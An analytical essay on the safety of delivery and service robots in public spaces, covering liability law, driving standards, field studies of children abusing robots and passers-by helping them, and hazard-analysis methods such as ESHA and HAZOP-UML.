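Criminal law would rank low in the order of risk reduction, at about the level of a warning sign. It influences only people who know the rule, fear the penalty and think before they act, so it doesn't influence small children. It also didn't deter Marvin, who told Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, that she had thought she "had more rights than the robot did".

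The police also tend to arrive after the hazardous event. Reisinger (2017) reported the arrest of a man in Mountain View, California, who had allegedly knocked over a security robot. The arrest may have deterred others, but it could not have protected anyone standing beside the robot when it fell. Developers also cannot assume that the police will act. The Philadelphia police were not investigating the kick in March 2026, or an earlier incident in which a pedestrian sat on a robot, though they said people could face vandalism charges.

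An operator could still claim some benefit from criminal law if people blocked robots less often after an arrest, but nobody seems to have published figures on this for Philadelphia. Traffic law is the best case for relying on legal rules, because most people follow it for their own safety and observers can count those who don't. Pennsylvania classes delivery robots as pedestrians, which gives them a legal place on the pavement but does not show that people will make way.

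Relying on arrests might also make the design worse. A company that treats blocking as a police matter has less reason to work out what a blocked robot should do, and may be tempted to let the robot edge past people's legs. Better options include waiting where others can get round it, turning back, or letting a remote worker cancel the delivery.

### How driving standards put numbers on foreseeability

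Even when everyone agrees that an act is foreseeable, a developer has to decide how much of it to plan for. For example, knowing that a child may run into the road is not enough to set a braking distance. Developers of driverless cars have faced this problem, and two of their standards are useful well beyond cars.

ISO 21448 (2022) concerns hazards that arise without a fault. A camera may work as specified and still miss a pedestrian against low sun because the specification or the technology was inadequate. Under the standard, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting its use, and look for unknown ones through testing and observation. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver dozing off while an assistance system is steering, but not deliberate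 acts that clearly violate the intended use.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that a car with working sensors can be hazardous if its design omits something pedestrians do every day, whether or not the law allows it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

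The engineering standard IEEE 2846 (2022) makes it harder to leave such an assumption unstated. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a driverless car's safety models must consider, including how fast someone may move, how hard the vehicle in front may brake, how quickly a person may change direction and how long they take to react. The developer must set a limit for each one. People can still disagree about these limits, because the standard does not fix them, but they can see which limits they disagree about.

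Suppose a person is standing s metres to the side of the strip of road that a car is about to drive over. The car travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate a. It needs t + v/a seconds to stop, and in that time covers vt + v²/2a metres. If the person may set off towards the road at speed u, the car will always have stopped before they reach its path as long as

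u(t + v/a) ≤ s, which means v ≤ a(s/u − t)

Suppose a person is 4 metres from the car's path (s), and the car starts braking after half a second (t) and slows at 5 metres per second squared (a). ISO 13855, the standard on how fast people approach machines, uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. On that assumption, the car can travel at up to 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, and needs 15 metres to stop. If the person is a child who might sprint at 4 metres per second, the limit falls to 2.5 metres per second, or 9 km/h, and the car needs 1.9 metres to stop. To keep travelling at 36 km/h, the car would need the child to be at least 10 metres from its path.

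(This rule is stricter than it needs to be. A car that is still far away can brake in time from a higher speed, and one that is nearly level with the child may be past before the child gets there.)

Few passengers would put up with a car that slowed to 9 km/h for every child on a pavement. But a car that assumes children move at 1.6 metres per second will have too little margin when one runs. People disagree about how often a child who is standing still will dash out without warning, and about how much risk is acceptable. A developer could have the car assume that a child might run only where there are signs of trouble, such as a ball in the road or a school nearby. The safety case then depends on the car recognising those signs, which needs its own evidence.

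The same calculation works for a serving robot, with different values of s and a. ISO's 2024 draft for service robots includes an example method for evaluating braking distance, but the designer must still decide how fast to assume people will approach.

### Who pays when a bystander is hurt

*Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (NBC News, July 2026) reports that a woman is suing Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down in 2023 while she was working as an attendant in a university parking garage. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) mentions a New Jersey cyclist who plans to sue Uber and an autonomous-vehicle company because a robot allegedly struck him. Neither report describes a ruling, so the cases show only that people who never used a robot are bringing or planning claims.

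Strict product liability (liability without proof of negligence) developed in American law around users and consumers, so the position of bystanders was unclear at first. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the Supreme Court of California extended it to them. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, if anything, because buyers can inspect a product and choose a different one. The argument applies with some force to a pedestrian hit by a robot from a company she has never heard of.

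Bystanders rarely have the evidence to win a claim. Upworthy's *Uber's delivery robot hit a woman on the street* describes a 25-year-old in Philadelphia who was waiting at a traffic light in May 2026 when a robot weighing about 150 pounds bumped and scratched her. After ten phone calls, she concluded that the government was not tracking such incidents.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, addresses several of these problems. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover robots already in use. Any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim, including a bystander with no contract. Software counts as a product. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume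 a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect or causal link that is at least likely if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive's test is the safety that a person is entitled to expect, judged by what the public at large may expect. Courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), referred to "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse", but the final article omits "and misuse". The omission seems to have limited effect, because a recital (an explanatory passage that guides courts) extends foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as lapses of concentration or the behaviour of children. The recital adds that warnings cannot make a defective product safe.

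Another recital limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". ISO's definition has no such restriction. If courts read "lawful" strictly, a car maker might argue that it need not expect pedestrians to cross where the law forbids it. That argument would be a bad basis for a safety case, since the Tempe crash shows what can happen when a design doesn't account for such pedestrians.

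Under the European Union's product liability directive, a company remains fully liable to the injured person when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The directive's example is an attacker who exploits a security weakness. Suppose a vandal kicks over a robot, and its badly designed battery catches fire and injures a passer-by. The manufacturer cannot reduce the passer-by's compensation by blaming the vandal, though national law may let it recover money from him.

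A court may reduce compensation when the injured person, or someone for whom the injured person is responsible, is at fault. On a plain reading, a manufacturer cannot use a parent's inattention to reduce an injured child's compensation, because children are not responsible for their parents. National courts will have to decide whether that reading is right.

Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after sale, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not when the defect comes from software within their control, including machine learning. If passers-by teach a robot to drive too close to people, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the robot kept a safe distance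 when it was sold.

The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Pure financial loss and invasion of privacy do not by themselves support a claim, so the directive offers little help to the restaurant with the absurd order or the person in an altered photograph. Other law may apply, as when a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

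### Manufacturer, operator and the person who acted

The directive makes manufacturers, importers and some other suppliers liable. A restaurant that only runs a serving robot is usually not among them, so a claim against it would rest on national law and typically depend on whether the restaurant was careless. That is often the right test for operators, since they choose the aisle, the hours and the staff. In Philadelphia, the robots were supposed to stop work at 10 p.m., but the one that someone kicked over was reportedly still out at midnight, and whoever kept it running had some influence over how many drunk people it encountered.

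One company can have several roles. A delivery firm that builds robots for its own use is also their manufacturer under the directive, and a company that puts its name on someone else's robot, presenting itself as the manufacturer, is treated as one too. A person who misuses a robot, for example by kicking it, may also owe compensation or face punishment. Blaming that person does not make the company less responsible for letting the robot work without a safe way to fall.

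*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Elish compares the nearest human to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her main cases are trained operators, such as the crew of Air France flight 447 and the staff of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

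The aftermath in Tempe partly fits the pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death. The safety driver, who investigators found had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had a duty to watch the road, so the blame was at least partly deserved. But the Safety Board also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers, and punishing the driver did not fix either problem.

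Members of the public can also be crumple zones, taking the blame when a system fails, and they have less protection than pilots. They have no training record to show they acted properly and no access to the robot's data. A claim like "the mother should have been watching" sounds plausible whether or not the robot was moving too fast.

### How much a manufacturer must foresee

The argument that a foreseeable act by the public cannot excuse the manufacturer runs roughly as follows:

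1. If an act is foreseeable, the manufacturer can plan for it before anyone gets hurt.
2. The manufacturer chooses the design and can collect data from every robot in service, while a bystander has neither the choice nor the data.
3. An excuse is fair only if the harm depended on something outside the manufacturer's influence.
4. So the act may explain how the harm happened, but it does not excuse a failure to plan for it.

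Almost any misuse becomes foreseeable at a large enough scale. Suppose that a person climbs into a robot's cargo box in one encounter in a million. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each have 200 encounters a day, this would happen about once every five days. If manufacturers had to prevent all harm from every act they could predict, nobody could sell a bicycle, a ladder or a kitchen knife, and delivery robots would disappear even if they replaced more dangerous vans.

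American courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under it, a claimant harmed through reasonably foreseeable misuse must still show a defect, which for a design generally means that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. The commentary adds that sellers need not take precautions against every conceivable use and abuse. Intertek therefore slightly overstates the rule when it reads the Restatement as making manufacturers liable for reasonably foreseeable misuse, alteration and modification.

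This reply seems right about what a manufacturer must prevent, but it is not a reason to leave predictable acts out of the analysis. Listing them takes little effort, and a company that runs a fleet will see most of them anyway. The word "reasonable" is more useful when it describes the precaution. No affordable design will stop people in Philadelphia from kicking robots, and a manufacturer should not have to guarantee that they won't. It can reasonably make the robot light, round off its edges, have the motors cut out when it tips over, and send someone to pick it up before a blind pedestrian walks into it.

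## What field studies show about people around robots

A developer may be able to estimate how many children in a hundred will kick a robot in a shopping centre, and when that number rises, even though nobody can say whether a particular child who meets it will. Insurers price car insurance in much the same way, without knowing which drivers will crash. A safety case can use such rates if they are reasonably steady and someone has measured them in a place like the one where the robot will work.

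### Abuse of a robot in an Osaka shopping centre

The most detailed figures come from the Osaka complex where unsupervised children blocked a robot on purpose. Brščić, Kidokoro, Suehiro and Kanda (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, coded 185 interactions with Robovie II, a wheeled, talking robot with arms and a head. They classed 19, about 10%, as abusive. Elektor's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children* describes children who surrounded the robot so it could not leave, called it names, covered its sensors, kicked it and bent its joints. Some also learned to stop it with its bumper switch.

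The researchers use "abuse" to describe how children treat the robot. This matters for human safety because a child hitting a heavy machine is close to it, and the machine may fall on someone if a child pushes it hard. The 10% therefore measures exposure to a hazard, and the injury rate could be far lower.

Abuse was more likely the longer an interaction lasted, the more other children were there, and when no parents were nearby. The researchers fitted a logistic model, which turns circumstances like these into a probability. If n is the number of other children and t is the time in seconds, then

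log-odds of abuse = −3.084 + 0.5935n + 0.003218t

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of abuse. Some values:

| Other children | Time | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 seconds | 0.048 |
| 1 | 30 seconds | 0.084 |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 0.23 |
| 1 | 200 seconds | 0.136 |

(The paper prints 0.048 for one other child at 30 seconds, but its own coefficients give that value only when there is no other child. A developer who copied the printed figure would understate the risk by about 40%.)

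Each additional child multiplies the odds that the robot is abused by about 1.8, the same increase as when a child stays roughly three minutes longer. The number of children around the robot is therefore a much better warning sign than how long one of them has been there. The equation has no term for parents, so it gives the same probability whether or not a child is holding a parent's hand.

Even with three other children present, any single interaction at 30 seconds probably won't turn abusive. A robot that left whenever the probability of abuse reached 0.23 would leave unnecessarily about three times out of four. That may be worthwhile if leaving does little harm, but it means the model predicts which situations are risky much better than it predicts what a particular child will do.

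Totals are easier to predict. If 10% of interactions are abusive and each is independent, 10,000 interactions will nearly always contain between 940 and 1,060 abusive ones. But children tend to arrive in groups. If they came in fives and everyone in a group behaved alike, the range would widen to about 870 to 1,130. That range is still fairly narrow, but it assumes that the 10% rate stays the same, which is doubtful for another building or robot.

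Nineteen abusive cases are also few for estimating two effects at once, since a common rule of thumb is at least ten cases per variable. The finding that company and time both raise the risk is more reliable than the estimated coefficients.

### Leaving before the abuse starts

The researchers then combined the model with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could anticipate a risky situation and leave early. They tested this predictive planning and ordinary planning in the mall for 40 minutes each. Under ordinary planning, 7 of 31 children were abusive, compared with 1 of 26 under predictive planning. The robot's average speed rose from 260.7 to 321.3 millimetres per second, presumably because fewer children stood in its way.

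The paper reports a chi-squared test with a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. That test is an approximation that becomes unreliable with small numbers, and fewer than five abusive children would be expected in each condition if the planning made no difference. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06.

Whether the p-value falls above or below 0.05 matters little. A bigger problem is that both tests treat the children as independent, when the same team's model implies that they aren't. One boisterous group could account for most of the seven, and in 40 minutes chance would determine which condition that group encountered. Even if the children were independent, 1 in 26 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%. The trial is a good reason to try predictive planning, but it isn't strong enough evidence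 for a developer to claim "reduces abuse from 23% to 4%" in a safety case.

Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, point out that escaping also required the robot to interrupt its task and move somewhere safer, such as a busier part of the mall. Average speed does not capture this interruption, which is a bigger problem for a robot delivering food than for one on patrol.

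### Why children do it, and how it spreads

Over 13 days, researchers also obtained 23 valid interviews with children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot in the mall. According to Elektor, 35% said they did it for enjoyment, 22% out of curiosity, and 17% because they were following others. (Elektor reports 28 children, but the percentages fit 8, 5 and 4 children out of 23.) Most considered the robot human-like, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing to it.

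Those answers count against designing a robot to rely on sympathy. A child who is curious about how the robot will react gets a reward each time it speaks, even if it is politely asking the child to move. Small children are not very reliable at explaining their own motives, and they may not tell the whole truth to an adult who has just seen them kick something. Still, enjoyment and curiosity fit what they did, and neither gives reason to think that a warning sign would have helped.

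Watching children showed the influence of other children more clearly than asking them did. In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) began with nine children who had seriously abused a robot and traced what each one did from first noticing it to walking away. They identified four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. They also identified five social events that seemed to move a child from one stage to the next, and tested these on larger samples.

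For the earlier stages, the researchers coded 12 hours of data covering 522 children who visited the area. Children were more likely to approach when others were already there, to start mild abuse when another child was doing it, and to become physically abusive after another child had. For the last stage, the researchers used 40 hours of data that included 363 children who had physically abused the robot. Those whose companions joined in or encouraged them were more likely to go further.

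These findings are correlations, and friends resemble each other, so a group of children may all kick a robot because they are all rough, not because they copy one another. The order of events makes copying plausible, but only an experiment could properly separate the two explanations.

If children do copy one another, small differences between places can have large effects. Suppose each child who hits the robot leads m others, on average, to do the same. If m is below 1, each child who starts on their own leads to an average total of 1/(1 − m) children hitting the robot, including the first. That total is two when m is 0.5 and five when m is 0.8. Two malls with equally well-behaved children could therefore report very different amounts of abuse because one has a play area beside the robot's route. Stopping the first child would also prevent more abuse than stopping the fifth.

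### A robot that gets angry

Nishiwaki and colleagues tried to stop that first child without making the robot leave. They gave Robovie II three styles of anger, which they called furious, quiet and scolding. The robot kept an internal score from 0 to 100, which rose by 2 points for each second that someone blocked it and fell by half a point for each second that nobody did, so it calmed down more slowly than it got angry, as people do. It showed mild anger at 65 and strong anger at 95, so a child had to stand in front of it for about half a minute to get the first reaction and 48 seconds to get the second.

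Twenty-three children aged seven to nine each met the robot four times, once in each angry style and once in a version that only asked them to move. Between arithmetic exercises, each child had a six-minute break in a room where the robot drove back and forth. An adult working with the researchers blocked the robot by standing in front of it, asked the child to try it, and then moved to a corner. The researchers then recorded how often and for how long the child blocked the robot.

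Children blocked the robot 4.65 times on average when it merely asked them to move, and 37% less often (2.91 times) when it acted furious and shouted things like "Get out of the way, now!" Quiet and scolding anger had no statistically significant effect, although the children recognised both as anger. None of the styles significantly changed the total time children spent in the robot's way, partly because a few children weren't deterred at all and stayed for very long periods.

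If the danger lies in a child stepping in front of a moving robot, fewer approaches should mean fewer accidents, but the experiment found no clear benefit for dangers that depend on how long a child stands next to the robot. The furious robot also rotated on the spot and swung its arm from side to side as though shaking someone off, which puts more moving parts near a child to make the child go away. A developer would have to show that the deterrent effect justified the extra movement.

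The children's other behaviour is at least as useful to an engineer as their blocking. One child lay down in front of the robot and pretended to sleep. Others often walked close behind or beside it, and the robot did not react because it treated only people in front as obstructions. A developer who had planned for children standing in the way could have missed both behaviours, and a robot that reverses could hit a child directly behind it.

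In the laboratory, an adult had invited these children to misbehave towards the robot, and some of them did not take its patrol seriously. Thirteen expressed curiosity or amusement about its behaviour, and one found its anger "a little amusing". Shouting could therefore attract children as well as drive them away, especially in a mall with an audience. Nishiwaki and colleagues are unsure whether robots should show anger to people, and they ask who would be responsible if a robot frightened a child badly. They suggest trying other methods first and letting anger build more slowly than it did in the experiment.

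### Passers-by who help

Studies of commercial delivery robots on pavements have found people much friendlier. For *Inconsequential Encounters* (2025), Dobrosovestnova watched Starship robots in Tallinn for one or two hours a day on four days in December 2021. She saw people help a robot five times. Three times they freed it from snow by clearing a path with a foot or pushing it, once someone lifted an electric scooter out of its way, and once someone pressed the button at a crossing. She saw no bullying beyond people standing in front of a robot or nudging it to see what would happen. Many of the 194 social media posts she collected described helping a robot, and none mentioned bullying.

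The figure of five acts of kindness in a few hours is hard to judge without knowing how many people walked past a stuck robot and left it there. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* quotes the police on a robot that was struggling in the snow by a crossing and that no pedestrian had helped. It got itself out just as an officer went to look, and the police then stopped the traffic so that it could cross. Social media has a similar bias, since people post about rescuing a robot more readily than about ignoring one.

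A field study on a university campus in Sydney comes closer to supplying the denominator. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), Yu, Wang and colleagues built a robot that looked like a delivery robot and had it stop in front of a puddle with leaves in it, as if unsure whether to go on. Researchers secretly steered it. Anyone who bent down and looked through a pair of lenses on top could read what the problem was and tell the robot what to do. Later versions waved a small flag, and at one site the robot also beeped. People helped 29 times in 15.5 hours.

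The counts of passers-by, which the researchers estimated from 15 minutes of video at each site, allow a rough comparison:

| Site | Passers-by per minute | Hours | Times people helped | Times per hour | Passers-by per act of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement outside a faculty building | 7.3 | 6.5 | 14 | 2.2 | About 200 |
| Main pedestrian path | 28.2 | 5.5 | 10 | 1.8 | About 930 |
| Courtyard | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.4 | About 210 |

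The busiest site had about four times as many people per minute as the first one but slightly less help per hour. The sites differed in other ways, and the signals changed during the study, so this is only suggestive. But it is a warning against assuming that a robot in a crowded street will soon find a helper. Overall, help came about once every half hour. (The robot spent part of that time driving back to its starting point, so the real waits were shorter.)

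Yu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine had not realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it was in difficulty, but most thought they should not touch someone else's property or that a professional should deal with it. A company could not easily talk people out of these considerate reasons without also encouraging strangers to handle its robots.

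Most of the people who helped simply told the robot that it was safe to proceed. This was harmless in the study because the puddle was shallow and a researcher decided when to drive. A robot that relied on a stranger's answer would be leaving a safety decision to someone who may be mistaken, joking or a child. It would be wiser for the robot to treat the answer as one more piece of evidence, and to ignore it when deciding whether to enter a road.

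Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022), in *With a Little Help of Humans*, conclude that human help is a reasonable way to deal with the difficulties robots face in uncontrolled places, but they worry about the ethics of a commercial service that depends partly on passers-by. Whether relying on passers-by is safe depends largely on what happens while nobody helps. It is fine if a stuck robot only delays someone's groceries, but half an hour is far too long for a robot to block a curb cut, so the operator needs a remote worker or a van for such cases.

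The helper needs protection too. Someone who steps into a snowy road to push a 35 kg robot takes a risk that nobody has prepared them for, and the safety case should include it. An operator that doesn't record these rescues will also overestimate what its robots can do. Some people posting about the Tallinn robots argued against helping for a similar reason, saying that developers need to know where their machines get stuck.

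### Passers-by who make way

Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, followed delivery robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton in England and recorded about 12 hours of video. Most of the time, people paid the robots hardly any attention and adjusted their own paths slightly to let them through. Some people helped or hindered the robots. One person pressed a crossing button for a robot, another pulled a robot's antenna in passing, and young children blocked one while they inspected it. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) mentions a window cleaner who paused work to let delivery robots pass.

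Pelikan and colleagues argue that the robots move smoothly partly because of what the people around them do. This is a problem for a safety case, because a company could count thousands of trips without a collision and credit its navigation software when pedestrians had done much of the avoiding. The record would then support only the claim that the robot is safe among people who move out of its way.

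Cheon and Shin (2025) saw similar behaviour in Seoul. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, they spent a week walking beside delivery robots in each of two districts. The robots had been in service for more than a year, so their novelty should largely have worn off. People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside and instead sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request.

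People generally gave way to the robots in both districts, but the hazards were quite different. In a central area with about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, people walked fast and looked straight ahead, often while talking on the phone. Many saw the knee-high robots late, and near-collisions and last-moment dodges were frequent. In a quieter district on the edge of the city, people stopped to watch, and some opened the lids of parked robots while waiting for their food.

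The average rate at which people make way for a robot can also mislead, because it does not show how unevenly the risk is spread. Even if 99% of passers-by step aside in time, some people are slow or unable to do so at almost every encounter, because they are blind, use a walking frame or are toddlers. They face more risk than someone who is occasionally inattentive, and the 99% figure does not describe their chance of moving in time. A developer needs separate figures for them, or a robot that does not need them to move.

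Researchers are at an early stage of measuring even the ordinary adjustments people make around robots. Marohn recorded how pedestrians in West Hollywood veered, stopped or changed speed near delivery robots, but had only 25 observations and calls for a larger study. By the rule of three, a reaction that never appeared in 25 independent encounters could still occur in up to about 12% of all such encounters.

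### From curious children to commercial fleets

A company that wants to use the Osaka results for a fleet of delivery robots would be applying them to a different kind of robot and a different group of people. Robovie II has a head and arms, talks to people and moves at about a third of a metre per second. A Starship robot is a knee-high box on six wheels that travels faster than walking pace when its path is clear. The Osaka researchers studied children, many of them without a parent close by, while most people on a city pavement are adults on their way somewhere.

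The social pattern probably applies to other robots. Children blocked faceless delivery robots in England too, and in Sydney people were more willing to approach the robot after seeing others do so. It seems safe to assume that groups are bolder than individuals around most robots, so a developer can plan for groups before collecting local data.

The constant in the Osaka model, −3.084, does not carry over to other settings because it reflects how often children abused that robot in that mall. There is no reason to expect the same value outside a school in Leeds. A developer might keep the two variables, collect local observations and re-estimate all three coefficients. The 37% reduction from furious anger transfers even less well, because it comes from Japanese children of a narrow age range, each alone with the robot except for an adult in the corner.

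The friendliness people showed robots in the street studies also does not carry over to every hour of the day. Cheon and Shin worked on weekdays, typically from 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m., and in the central district an employee of the robot company watched from a distance. In England, the people filming robots walked behind them. Someone inclined to kick a robot may well hold back when an adult with a camera is following it. The robot that someone kicked over in Philadelphia was reportedly out at midnight, when no researcher was likely to be watching.

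People don't always pester a new robot and then lose interest. Most people in Sydney ignored a robot even though it was the only one on the campus, and people in Seoul were still opening lids after a year. A developer therefore can't discount bad behaviour in a pilot by assuming it will fade.

*A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) draws on a combined 42 years of experience with robots in public places. It says that academic publishing gives researchers little incentive to report failures, so teams repeat one another's mistakes. One problem it treats as familiar to experts is a robot that stops abruptly and startles the people around it into dodging. A developer who relied only on published studies would probably underestimate such events, and could learn a good deal by calling a few of the researchers who ran those studies.

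Longer studies of commercial fleets are now under way. *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-year study of the first delivery robots to run without human escorts in Stockholm. The researchers will film the robots across the seasons on narrow pavements used by tourists, cyclists, older residents and families with prams. The project's partners include the city, the national transport agency and Starship, the company that runs the robots. This gives the researchers unusual access, though Starship has some reason to be careful about what it shares because its permit depends on the agency. Early discussions have already raised the lack of clear standards for the sounds and lights that robots use to signal to people.

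Fleet operators could answer many of the remaining questions from their own recordings, whereas most outside researchers have to collect evidence by following robots on foot. If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 had 200 encounters a day, the fleet would meet as many people in a minute or two as the Osaka researchers coded in total. Someone would still have to watch a sample of the recordings and decide what counts as a near-collision, an act of help or an attack.

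## Hazard analysis with people as a variable

Recordings from a fleet can show what people have already done around robots, but a developer also has to work out what people might do before a new robot enters service. This is part of hazard analysis, a systematic search for situations in which a system could contribute to harm. Much of hazard analysis developed in chemical plants and aviation, where analysts mostly ask how equipment might fail, but in a shop people's behaviour matters at least as much as equipment failure.

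Suppose a supermarket uses a wheeled robot to carry orders from the stockroom to a collection counter. It comes up to an adult's waist, travels at walking pace and asks people in its way to step aside. In one aisle it meets a four-year-old whose parent is reading a label.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call children unpredictable may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different treatment.

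Some behaviour is random but has a known rate, as with the robot abuse in Osaka. A developer can treat such behaviour statistically, for example by counting how often children wander out from between two shelves as the robot passes, allowing for error, and checking that the resulting risk is low enough.

Other behaviour is unforeseen. For example, a child might sit on the bottom shelf with both legs stretched across the aisle, below the height the robot's sensor scans. Statistics can't help here, because analysts don't collect data on behaviour they haven't thought of. To find it, the developer needs to search more widely, with more people, more places and better prompts.

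The third kind is deliberate, as when a child hides at the end of a shelf and jumps out to make the robot stop. An average rate can badly understate this risk. Suppose children step out of a certain gap at random six times an hour, and the robot cannot avoid anyone who appears in the last 0.8 seconds before it passes. The chance that a child appears in that window on any one pass is 6/3,600 × 0.8, or about one in 750. With 100 passes a day, that is roughly once a week. A child who waits for the robot chooses the moment, so the chance on that pass is close to one. The developer should therefore use a worst-case bound, assuming that the child appears at the worst possible moment and choosing a speed at which the robot can still stop or will do little harm if it can't.

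These kinds of behaviour overlap. The children in Osaka abused the robot deliberately, but researchers could estimate how often. A developer can use statistics for how often people attempt such abuse and a worst-case bound for what happens when they do. Unforeseen behaviour can also become known. In the Japanese experiment with an angry robot, a child lay down in front of it and pretended to sleep. Other developers can now add that behaviour to their lists and start counting how often it occurs.

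### Searching the surroundings

Engineers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory developed Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA) after an ordinary method proved inadequate. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes six sessions in 2011 in which the engineers used that method to analyse a design for a robot waiter. They divided the robot's job into tasks, such as picking up a drink, and combined each task with guidewords, which are short prompts like "omission" or "late". This worked well for faults inside the robot, such as a gripper that lets a cup slip.

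The discussion kept drifting to what the robot waiter might run into. The engineers could not judge how serious crossing the room too fast would be until they knew whether the robot would hit a chair or a child. Their guidewords did not prompt them to think of children, and the task list included only those things outside the robot that it needed for its work.

They concluded that they had covered only the robot's mission. A non-mission interaction is an encounter outside the system's task that the system must still handle safely. The supermarket robot's meeting with the child is an example, because the child has not ordered anything. Dogramadzi and colleagues think handling such interactions may be most of what an autonomous robot has to be able to do. If so, even a thorough list of the robot's tasks will leave out most of the people it meets.

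With ESHA, analysts start from the surroundings and work through three classes of things. The right-hand column applies them to the supermarket.

| Class | Subdivisions | What analysts might list |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, anything else | A wet floor by the freezers; glare from a window |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Points, lines, surfaces, volumes | Reins between a parent and a toddler; spilt rice; a rolling ball |
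| Agents | Automatic machines, other robots, animals, humans | A sliding door; a cleaning robot; a guide dog; the child |

Sorting objects by shape reflects how a robot's sensors perceive them, and it can also help analysts think of hazards. An analyst looking for "lines" may think of a toddler's reins, which a robot could miss when it heads for the gap between two people.

For each item, the analysts write down how the robot should deal with it, how that could go wrong, what would happen as a result and what might prevent it. One group in the Bristol trials used prompts such as "failure to interact" and "too much interaction". Suppose a child is sitting on the floor. If the robot fails to interact, it doesn't detect the child and drives over the child's leg, so it needs a sensor near the ground. If it interacts too much, it stops to chat and the child follows it into the stockroom, so it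 should perhaps keep quiet around children.

The Bristol trials were small. At a workshop in September 2011, four people applied ESHA to the robot waiter for less than two hours. They found many hazards, but they needed help from the method's developers and left one column of the worksheet empty. Researchers working on a search-and-rescue robot had difficulty because none of them knew enough about rescues.

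The most extensive trial was a 2012 master's project on a robot that would guide people round a care home. The student listed visiting children, with their size, running speed, inattention and posture, and noted that they might play with the robot. One of the postures was lying down, which a child did in the published experiment more than a decade later. The student produced the list by brainstorming, without visiting a care home. This is encouraging, but one good guess does not show how many hazards the student missed, and none of the trials measured this.

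ESHA's classification also doesn't divide "humans" any further, so the student had to think of children and their postures from general knowledge. ESHA is therefore more useful for remembering that a child may be present than for working out what the child might do.

### Changing one step at a time

The process industries have used HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability", since the 1970s. Analysts combine a property of the plant with a guideword to identify a possible hazard. For example, "temperature" and "more" give overheating. A meeting between a person and a robot in a supermarket aisle has no obvious equivalent of temperature. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, takes the properties from UML, a standard set of diagrams for describing systems. One of these, the sequence diagram, shows in order what people and the robot do to each other.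 Each action, whether a word, a gesture or a push, is called a "message".

The supermarket robot's developer might draw this sequence:

1. The child stands in the robot's path.
2. The robot stops.
3. The robot asks the child to step aside.
4. The child steps aside.
5. The robot drives on.

The analyst then applies each guideword to each message. Most of the deviations below concern the child stepping aside, and the last concerns the robot's request.

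| Guideword | General meaning | What might happen in the aisle |
|---|---|---|
| No | The message is not sent | The child stays put |
| Other than | An unexpected message is sent | The child hugs the robot |
| As well as | Another message is sent too | The child steps aside and grabs a bag from the robot |
| Before | The message comes before it should | The child steps aside before the robot has stopped, just as it swerves the same way |
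| Part of | Only some of the messages are sent | The child moves over but leaves a foot in the way |
| Less | A value is lower than intended | The child moves ten centimetres |
| Other than (receiver) | The message goes to the wrong party | A second child hears the request and steps back into the robot's path |

Two of these hazards come from children who are trying to help. A developer who thought only about naughty children would probably miss them.

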